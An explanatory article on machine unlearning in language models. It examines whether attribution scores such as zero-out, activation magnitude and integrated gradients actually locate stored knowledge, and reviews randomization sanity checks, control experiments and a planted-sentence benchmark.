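# When attribution scores misidentify where a language model stores knowledge it should forget

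## What attribution scores are and why unlearning uses them

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. For a large language model, that data may be a copyrighted novel, instructions for handling a pathogen, or someone's home address. Many unlearning methods start by looking for where the model stores the unwanted material. They give each part of the model an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributes to a chosen output, and then change only the parts that score highest. Identifying the responsible parts is called localization, and unlearning that may change only a chosen subset of the model's parameters is called localized unlearning.

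Suppose a language model was trained on a web page containing a phone number, and it now produces the number whenever someone types the owner's name and "Contact me at". The owner wants the number removed from the model and, in the European Union, can cite the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists this right among the laws that motivate unlearning research.

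The clean remedy is to delete the page and retrain the model from scratch. Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as making the changed model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also treat retraining as the gold standard. But retraining to remove ten digits requires the complete original training set and roughly as much computation as the original training. Requests also keep arriving, as Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, so a developer who retrained for each one would never finish.

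### Adjusting the model instead of retraining it

So developers keep the trained model and adjust its weights. For that they need two collections of examples. The forget set holds the content to remove, here the sentences with the phone number. The retain set holds content that should survive. Fan and colleagues write the task as one minimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

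Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the response to it. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ gets smaller as the model gets worse at producing the unwanted responses. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

Most of the well-known methods differ in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of the unwanted response. This loss has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely. Gradient difference adds the retain loss to gradient ascent. Negative preference optimization (NPO) gives the loss a lower bound by comparing the current probability with the original model's, and its gradient weakens as the current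 probability drops below the original. SimNPO removes this comparison and instead averages the log-probability over the length of the response. Fan and colleagues proposed it after finding that NPO directed optimization effort to examples that were already easy to forget.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes SimNPO as working without any retain objective, but Fan and colleagues combine it with a retain loss. This difference matters for side effects, and it means that two results labeled SimNPO may come from different procedures.

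Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states rather than its output probabilities. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the internal representation of forget-set text toward a random vector while keeping the representation of retain-set text close to its original value.

None of these objectives limits which weights can change, and the damage to the model's other knowledge can be large. Fan and colleagues measured this damage on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, by making a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 5% of the material. TOFU's "model utility" score, which summarizes performance on everything outside the forget set, was 0.62 before unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.00, while gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO left it between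 0.56 and 0.58.

Splitting up that second score shows that the harm fell mainly on the material most similar to what was forgotten. On questions about general world facts, the three gentler methods barely reduced overlap with the correct answers, from 0.91 to between 0.88 and 0.90. On the invented authors whom the model was supposed to remember, overlap fell from 0.98 to 0.42 under gradient difference, 0.47 under NPO and 0.54 under SimNPO. A model retrained without the forget set scored 0.97. For the phone number, the most similar material would be other people's contact details and other sentences of the same form.

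This is why localization is appealing. If the number is stored in a few thousand weights out of billions, changing only those should leave neighboring knowledge intact. Li and colleagues rate ten families of unlearning methods as high, medium or low, and only the "locate-then-unlearn" family rates high for both preserving utility and forgetting robustly. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) object in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that work in this family focuses on designing the search and assumes that a well-located region makes for better unlearning.

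Researchers can also restrict an update without first locating the knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, describes an early version of the method that updates only three adjacent layers. The restriction was meant to save memory, and updating those layers was enough for unlearning. So the success of a narrow update is weak evidence that anyone has found where the knowledge is stored.

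### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

People expect a phone number to have a location in a language model because of a particular interpretation of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current models.

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLPs hold about two-thirds of the parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, note. They proposed reading the MLP as a memory with many small entries:

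$$\text{MLP}(x) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i\, v_i, \qquad h_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the vector that enters the layer for one token, and $d$ is the number of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron $i$ has two sets of weights, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key is multiplied with the input, and the function $f$ (in the simplest case, "replace negative numbers by zero") turns the result into the activation $h_i$. The neuron then adds $v_i$, scaled by $h_i$, to the layer's output. A close match between input and key gives a large $h_i$, so more of $v_i$ is added. On this account, the value vectors hold the contents of the memory, and the keys and activations determine when those contents are retrieved.

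In the ideal case, the model would have a neuron whose key matches the owner's name followed by "Contact me at" and whose value vector raises the probability of the right digits. Setting that vector to zero would remove the number from the model.

The evidence supports a looser claim. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 13, for example, responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The value vectors matched their keys' examples less reliably. In the upper layers, a value vector's top-ranked word was the actual next word in the key's strongest example at most about 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected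 by chance, but most neurons still had no match, and agreement in the lower ten layers was close to zero.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, which counts against the hope that a model stores each phone number in a single neuron. The layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron taken alone.

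*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) examines what each value vector contributes to the model's prediction. Because the MLP's output is added to the token's running vector, one can compute which words a single neuron's contribution, $h_i v_i$, makes more likely. Annotators could tie 55% of the most-promoted words to a recognizable concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on this interpretation and finds that the neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network for the purpose.

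Most of this foundational work studied older architectures. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) notes that Llama and Mistral models have gated MLPs, which researchers have studied less. A gated MLP's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, but each weight is a product of two terms, so a match with one key no longer determines the vector's weight by itself.

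### Three scores for a neuron

If the memory picture is good enough to work with, a method must pick out, from hundreds of thousands of neurons, the ones that matter for one phone number. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) puts several scores into a common notation, which makes them easy to compare.

Split the memorized text into a prompt $p$ ("Contact me at", with the name) and a continuation $s$ (the number), made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$. The memorization loss measures how badly the model predicts the continuation:

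$$\ell_\theta(p,s) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P_\theta(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$$

$P_\theta(s_t \mid p, s_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct token $s_t$, given the prompt $p$ and the earlier correct tokens $s_{<t}$. A well-memorized number has a loss near zero.

**Zero-out** switches off one neuron and records how much the loss rises:

$$A^l(i) \;=\; \ell_{\theta\setminus n_i^l}(p,s) \;-\; \ell_\theta(p,s)$$

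$A^l(i)$ is the attribution score of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $\theta\setminus n_i^l$ is the model with that neuron's activation set to zero. Zeroing a neuron to score it is a form of occlusion, which means scoring a part by removing or masking it and measuring how the output changes.

**The activation score** asks only how much a neuron writes:

$$A^l(i) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}^l|\,\lVert v_i^l\rVert$$

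$|h_{i,t}^l|$ is the size of the neuron's activation when the model is about to predict token $s_t$, and $\lVert v_i^l\rVert$ is the norm, or length, of its value vector. Their product is the size of the vector that the neuron adds to the output. Geva and colleagues used the same product in 2022 to identify a layer's dominant contributions. The formula doesn't include the correct digit, so a neuron that adds a large vector to every sentence, whatever the topic, scores high.

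**Integrated gradients** score a neuron by adding up gradients along a path from zero to the neuron's actual activation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. A gradient taken at a single point can mislead, because if the model is already certain of the digit, small changes to any activation have almost no effect and every neuron looks unimportant.

$$\text{IG}_i(z) \;=\; z_i \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad A^l(i) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{IG}_i(h_t^l)$$

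The vector $z$ holds the activations of the layer's neurons, and $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. $P(\alpha z)$ is the probability of the correct token when the activations are scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of their real values. The derivative measures how steeply that probability changes with neuron $i$'s activation at that point on the path. The score uses the layer's activations $h_t^l$ when the model predicts $s_t$, and averages over the $T$ tokens. In practice, a sum over a few steps, commonly 20, replaces the integral.

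A toy example shows how much these scores can disagree. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the right digit, so that its probability is $P = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2)$, and both activations equal 1. Switching off either neuron leaves the loss unchanged because the other still supplies the answer, so both get a zero-out score of 0. Integrated gradients scales both activations together by a factor $\alpha$ that runs from 0 to 1. The probability rises with each activation until $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and is flat after that, so each neuron scores $\tfrac12$. The activation score depends on the lengths of the two neurons' value vectors.

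Even "integrated gradients" refers to more than one score. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), which applied the method to the MLP neurons of BERT, defines the path for one neuron at a time: that neuron goes from 0 to its actual value while the others stay fixed at theirs. Integrating the gradient along this path gives the probability with the neuron at its actual value minus the probability with the neuron at zero. This is the zero-out score with probability in place of loss, and in the toy case it gives 0 instead of $\tfrac12$. A "gradient-based" score and an "occlusion-based" score are therefore not necessarily independent.

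People turn to cruder attribution scores because the others take much longer to compute. Chang and colleagues timed the scores on one 80-token sequence, using a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a single graphics processor. The activation score took 0.3 seconds, integrated gradients 43 minutes and zero-out about 8.5 hours. Zero-out would have taken almost six months for a collection of 500 sequences, so they left it out for that model.

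Some methods score parts of the network other than neurons. WAGLE scores individual weights, and MemFlex scores small add-on modules. Entropy-based scores measure how uncertain the model is about what comes next. They usually rank tokens in a text to choose which words to unlearn, so they help determine what goes into the forget loss more than where in the network to apply it.

### What a high score is evidence for

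With the phone number in mind, there are four things a developer might want to know.

- Which parts of the model carry the number while it is producing the answer?
- Which weights store the number?
- Which weights are the best ones to change, if the aim is to lose the number and little else?
- After the change, is the number gone, or has it only become harder to get out?

These questions generally have different answers, though they are easy to confuse because in the ideal case a single neuron would answer them all. An attention head may pass along the digits from an earlier token without storing them. The weights that do store the number may also store fifty others, in which case a developer might do less harm by changing another part of the model that it uses to retrieve the number.

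All three neuron scores come from running the model on a particular prompt, so they most directly measure which neurons carry information during that run. Causal tracing also measures carrying. It corrupts the input with noise, then restores internal states one at a time to see which bring the answer back. Inferring where the model stores the information requires also assuming that the key-value picture is right. Inferring that the storage location is the best place to edit requires another assumption, which Lee and colleagues call unverified.

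Even when the search finds the right neurons, whether the knowledge is gone depends on the edit. *DEPN* (2023) presents a method for the phone-number case that uses integrated gradients to find "privacy neurons" and then edits them. According to *Leaking LoRa* (2025), the edit sets the activation of each such neuron to zero. In the key-value formula, this makes $h_i = 0$, so the neuron adds nothing to the layer's output, but the value vector $v_i$ doesn't change. If the digits are in $v_i$, they are still in the model.

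Ren and colleagues organize their review around this difference, separating methods that aim to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent and NPO, from methods that aim only to suppress it in the output, such as RMU and localization methods like pruning. However, they also report growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge behave like suppression in practice. Lee and colleagues cite work in which current methods mostly changed how the model retrieves a fact and left the value vectors alone. Suppression may be enough for a filter on hazardous topics, but a person with a legal right to erasure could reasonably ask for more.

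### Checking a score without knowing the answer

According to Chang and colleagues, the main obstacle to checking whether a score has identified the wrong neurons is that there is no ground truth for where the knowledge is stored. When a model learns a phone number in ordinary training, nobody records which weights stored it. A researcher can only compare the neurons a score identifies with the result of some other procedure, usually another attribution method or something closely related to one.

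Switching off the chosen neurons to see whether the model still produces the number is itself occlusion, so it is not an independent check on attribution scores. It tests zero-out against a version of itself, and for a gradient score it measures how well gradients approximate occlusion. If the check and the score disagree, as they do in the toy case with two redundant neurons, the disagreement alone cannot show which is wrong. Agreement is not much more reliable, since both methods set activations to zero and would share any error this introduces. A successful edit doesn't show that the score found the right weights either, because enough training can make a model drop a fact by changing weights that never held it.

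*DEPN* reports results from such a check, using "exposure", a logarithmic measure of how high the model ranks the true phone number by probability among all possible numbers. Exposure was 15.54 before any edit. It fell to 9.78 after editing the neurons that the paper's method located, to 10.75 after editing neurons chosen by the older knowledge-neuron method, and to 12.48 after editing the same number of neurons at random.

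Editing the located neurons reduced exposure by 2.7 units more than editing random ones, roughly a sixfold difference in rank, so the score does carry some information about the phone numbers. Yet editing random neurons achieved more than half of the total reduction and left the model's general prediction quality unchanged, while editing the located neurons made it very slightly worse. A drop in exposure is therefore poor evidence that an edit hit the right place. Even the advantage over random neurons shows only that switching off the chosen neurons has a larger effect. The digits may be stored in those neurons, but the neurons may instead lie on the route to wherever the digits are stored, or matter for phone numbers of every kind.

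To tell these apart, we would need to learn where the knowledge is stored from something other than an attribution score, and no such source exists for knowledge that a model acquired in ordinary training.

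## Testing attribution methods on networks with scrambled weights

Researchers can check whether an attribution score depends on anything a model learned, even if they don't know where the model stores a particular phone number. They compute the score on the trained model, replace the weights with random numbers, and compute it again. A network with random weights stores no phone numbers, so if its scores look just like the trained model's, the trained model's scores are no evidence of where it stores one.

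Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Attribution scores for image classifiers usually take the form of saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributes to the classification and display the scores as a picture. People tended to trust a map that looked sensible, such as one whose bright pixels traced the bird in a photograph.

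### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and several small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. They randomized the weights in three ways:

- all at once;
- in a cascade, starting at the output and moving toward the input, with new maps after each step (17 steps for Inception);
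- one layer at a time, with every other layer left as trained.

They then used four measures to compare the maps from before and after. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which two maps rank the pixels. One used the signed scores, and the other used absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the edges visible in them.

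Randomization greatly changed both the plain gradient of the class score and Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation barely changed, however much of the network was random. This method also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each step on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also barely changed.

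Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception were randomized, and the absolute scores still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The mixed result follows from the formula, which multiplies each pixel's value by an averaged gradient. In an image of a white digit on black, the background pixels have the value zero, so they score zero whatever the weights are, and the digit stands out even when the gradients are noise.

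The second test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on randomly labeled images of digits until they got more than 95% of the false labels right. These networks can only memorize, so they do no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of networks trained on true labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated gradients changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape.

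For comparison, the paper shows the output of an ordinary edge detector, which has no trained weights. It looks strikingly like some of the saliency maps. An edge detector can highlight the right object, since objects have edges, but it doesn't use the network, so its output can't show what the network has learned.

The same reasoning applies to stored knowledge. Two networks with the same architecture, only one of which knows the phone number, differ only in their weights. A score that ignores the weights is the same for both, so a developer could not use it to tell which network knows the number, let alone which neurons store it.

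### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original results depend on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map should highlight the digit. A random network may also preserve the digit's outline, so its map highlights the digit too. The two maps then agree because the task is easy, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the method.

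They designed tasks where a correct map should look different from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient now both gave different maps for trained and random networks, so this modified test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

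Their evidence is example maps compared by eye, a method Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, although here the experimenters knew which object the map should highlight. The examples do show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, but its failure on the original tasks still stands. If a random network produces the same map as a trained one, the map is not evidence of what the trained one learned, even if it is correct.

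Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different problem: a useless map can get an excellent result. SSIM between two map patches $A$ and $B$ is a product of two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other compares how their pixels vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

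Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance within one patch, and $c$ is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average, so this factor and the whole product are close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may be partly why they did well in 2018. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly under randomization but was better than plain or integrated gradients at predicting which parts of an image would change the classification when blurred.

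They also argue that a good method can fail this test. Randomizing only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, a faithful map shouldn't highlight the grass before or after the randomization. Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a network with skip connections, its output scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Transformers also have skip connections, so a researcher who randomizes one layer of a language model should check that the model can no longer produce the phone number before expecting the attribution scores to change.

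*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient. It isn't sufficient because even an absurd method can pass the test. For example, a method could score each neuron by scrambling the digits of its weights into a new number. Randomizing the network would change every score, yet the scores would have nothing to do with phone numbers. Sensitivity is necessary only if the randomization destroys the knowledge in question, as Binder and colleagues' examples show.

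Results from images also don't necessarily hold for text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients changed as soon as they randomized the first layer, and the median similarity to the original scores fell to about zero. A word enters the model as a long vector, and its score is a sum over that vector's entries. Positive and negative contributions tend to cancel in this sum, so the input is much less visible in the scores than it is with images.

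These were scores for input words. When integrated gradients score a neuron, the multiplier is the neuron's activation, which depends on the weights of the layers below. Scrambling the weights layer by layer from the top leaves that activation unchanged until the scrambling reaches those lower layers, so the imprint seen in images could return. The activation score is even more vulnerable to this because it uses nothing from the layers above the neuron.

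### Random networks as controls for language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software detected "activity" related to the people's emotions because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

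The proposed test works as follows. Choose a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, and compute it for the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then run the same analysis on $B$ randomized networks to get $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

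The paper applies the test to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Words like "awful" are informative on their own, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to use it, so the result doesn't mean that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

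Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks on parts of speech. The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was far ahead of the random ones. Trained networks can therefore pass this control, which measures how much training adds to what the input and architecture already supply.

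Sparse autoencoders have done worse on these tests. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to break a model's internal states into many features, each active on only a few inputs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of the same models. A larger language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, these predictions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. The predictions were close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

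The range of tokens that features responded to did differ between the models. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Whether a random-network control detects a difference therefore depends on what researchers measure.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values during training. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For making targeted edits to the model's behavior, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The editing result is another reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of correct localization.

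Methods that intervene on a network can fail too. One of them replaces an internal state with the state from another input and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This requires a map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let this map be as complicated as necessary, it had enough freedom to fit anything, and they reached 100% agreement on randomly initialized language models, which cannot do the task.

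Zero-out, the activation score and integrated gradients have no trainable parts, so they cannot overfit in this way. They still have a simpler form of the salmon problem, because any list of scores has a top 1%, and a locate-then-unlearn method will select those neurons whether or not they store anything.

### Three controls for scores of stored knowledge

The most informative control is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. The score formulas need only the prompt and the correct digits, so a researcher can compute the scores on a model that has never seen the number. They may be much smaller, because this model gives the correct digits little probability, so the ranking of neurons matters more than the size of the scores. If the same neurons rank highest in both models, they probably help to produce phone numbers in general, or to process the owner's name, and switching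 them off would damage other people's entries. If different neurons rank highest, the scores depend on the model having learned this number. We'd expect that if the neurons store the number, but also if they only carry it from somewhere else.

The researcher could train a second model on the same names and numbers, but with each number assigned to the wrong person. Both models then memorize equally arbitrary pairs, and the researcher computes attribution scores in each model using the number it learned for each name. If the same neurons score highest in both models, the scores reflect the name or the sentence pattern rather than the link between name and number, which the owner wants removed. Different rankings are harder to interpret, because two training runs on identical data also produce somewhat different weights. The researcher needs another run on the true facts, with a different random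 seed, to see how much the rankings vary between such runs.

A network with random weights is the easiest control to run but the least specific. Comparing lists of neurons is pointless because neuron 50 of a random network has no relation to neuron 50 of the trained one, whereas pixel 50 is the same pixel in every network. The researcher has to compare a summary instead, such as how much of the total score the top 1% of neurons hold or which layers they are in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between attribution scores and the effects of actual interventions. If high scores cluster in the upper layers of random networks too, the same cluster in the trained model is not evidence that facts are stored there. If only the trained model shows the cluster, training produced it, though perhaps by teaching the model grammar rather than the fact being tested.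 The random weights should also match the trained ones in scale, as they did in some of Heap and colleagues' models, because the activation score grows with the length of the value vectors.

Some evidence comes from a related comparison within a single model, in which researchers compute the score for many facts and check how much the selected neurons overlap. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* reports about four neurons per fact in BERT, with almost no overlap between facts about different relations, such as a person's birthplace and a company's founder. Suppressing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average.

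*Darkness Visible* (2026) applies the same method to 20 prompts in a single layer with 3,072 neurons and finds nearly the opposite. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the prompts had different answers, such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to one group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. The paper argues that these neurons push the model toward common function words, so they strongly influence the output without storing the answer.

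The two experiments selected different numbers of neurons, so their overlaps aren't directly comparable, and 20 prompts is a small sample. Still, a score that selects the same neurons for Paris and Jupiter would likely fail the shuffled-facts control.

No study found so far runs any of these three controls on a score used to choose which parameters to unlearn. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) comes close to the first. It uses a classifier to score a model's responses by how much the forget set influenced them, and requires low scores for answers from a model retrained without that set. But the classifier scores text, not neurons or weights. *LACUNA* (2026) measures how precisely unlearning methods localize personal data and compares them with an oracle baseline. This tests location more directly, but doesn't show how a score behaves on a model that never saw the data.

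The never-trained control would take little extra work on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, because Fan and colleagues already compare unlearned models with one retrained without the forget set. A researcher would only have to compute the attribution scores again on that model.

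## Can the scores find a sentence planted in known neurons?

Controls like these can expose a score that doesn't depend on the fact, but they can't confirm that a score points to the right neurons. For that, researchers need a fact whose location they already know. In their INJ benchmark, Chang and colleagues trained a new sentence into a random selection of a model's value vectors, then counted how many of the corresponding neurons each attribution method found. In their DEL benchmark, they took text that a model had memorized in ordinary training, switched off the neurons that each method selected, and measured how much of the text the model could still produce.

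### Planting a sentence

The sentences are 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training text is older, so it doesn't contain these sentences.

For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% of its value vectors at random across all layers, and trained only those vectors. They stopped when the loss on the sentence fell below 0.05, which meant the model had memorized it from the first token on. In another version, they trained only 0.1%.

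Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so the planted vectors give a list of correct neurons. An attribution method selects the $k\%$ of neurons with the highest scores in each layer. Its recall is the share of the planted neurons that this selection includes:

$$\text{Recall@}k\% \;=\; \frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

$\Gamma$ is the set of planted neurons and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set the method selected. GPT-2 XL, one of the four models, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so 1% of its neurons is 3,072. Choosing that many at random would find about 31 of the planted ones.

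Chang and colleagues tested zero-out, the activation score and integrated gradients, along with two methods they adapted from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parts it can do without. Both pruning methods train a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the neurons' activations, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Slimming looks for a mask that keeps the sentence intact and is otherwise as small as possible:

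$$\min_{m}\;\; \ell_{\theta,m}(p,s) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l}\lVert m^l\rVert_1$$

Here $\ell_{\theta,m}$ is the memorization loss with the mask in place, $m^l$ holds the mask values for layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping neurons on. Every mask value starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. The final value is the neuron's attribution score.

Slimming tends to leave many neurons half on, although in the actual test a neuron is either on or off. Hard Concrete fixes this with random gates:

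$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\tfrac{u_i}{1-u_i}+\log m_i\Big)\right),\qquad \bar m_i=\min\big(1,\,\max(0,\;1.2\,\hat m_i-0.1)\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn at each training step, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the gate switches. The last operation stretches the gate's range slightly past 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many gates are exactly 0 or 1. Gradients can still adjust $m_i$, and the penalty now approximates the number of open gates.

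On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Slimming took about 12 seconds per sequence and Hard Concrete about a minute, far less than integrated gradients or zero-out. But Slimming and Hard Concrete are sensitive to their settings, which a user has to tune.

### How many planted neurons each method found

The table gives recall in percent when a method selects as large a share of neurons as Chang and colleagues planted.

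| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 47.5 | 36.8 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 19.3 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 29.3 |
| Zero-out | 4.1 | 14.3 | not run | not run |
| Activation score | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

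Chang and colleagues conclude that all five methods are promising, because all do much better than chance. That is a fair reading of the table, especially the columns with 0.1% planted, where even the activation score does at least 75 times better than chance. In that setting, every method except the activation score found more than half of the planted neurons in the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

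The results look worse if the goal is to edit the selected neurons. When integrated gradients select 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 130 of them are planted. An unlearning method restricted to that selection would leave about 96% of the planted vectors unchanged. Selecting five times as many neurons raises recall only to 13.3%, compared with 5% for random selection. Hard Concrete, the best method on this model, still misses seven in ten planted neurons.

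The benchmark could make these figures too low or too high. Chang and colleagues point out that some of the vectors they trained may contribute nothing to the sentence. The key-value formula suggests why, since it makes the training gradient for $v_i$ proportional to the activation $h_i$. If a neuron barely responds to any token of the sentence, its value vector gets almost no gradient, and any change to it has almost no effect on the output, but the benchmark still counts the neuron as correct. When only 0.1% of the vectors are trained, training has to use a larger share of them, and recall did rise in that version.

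The scores also reflect what the vectors contained before training. Training changes a value vector from $v_i$ to $v_i+\Delta_i$, and only $\Delta_i$ comes from the new sentence. Zero-out removes both parts. The activation score uses the length of the whole vector, which a small $\Delta_i$ may hardly change, so its poor result on GPT-2 XL isn't surprising. With INJ, the never-trained control from the previous section would take little extra work, since a researcher could compute the scores on the model before planting the sentence and see which ones rose afterward. The published results don't include that comparison.

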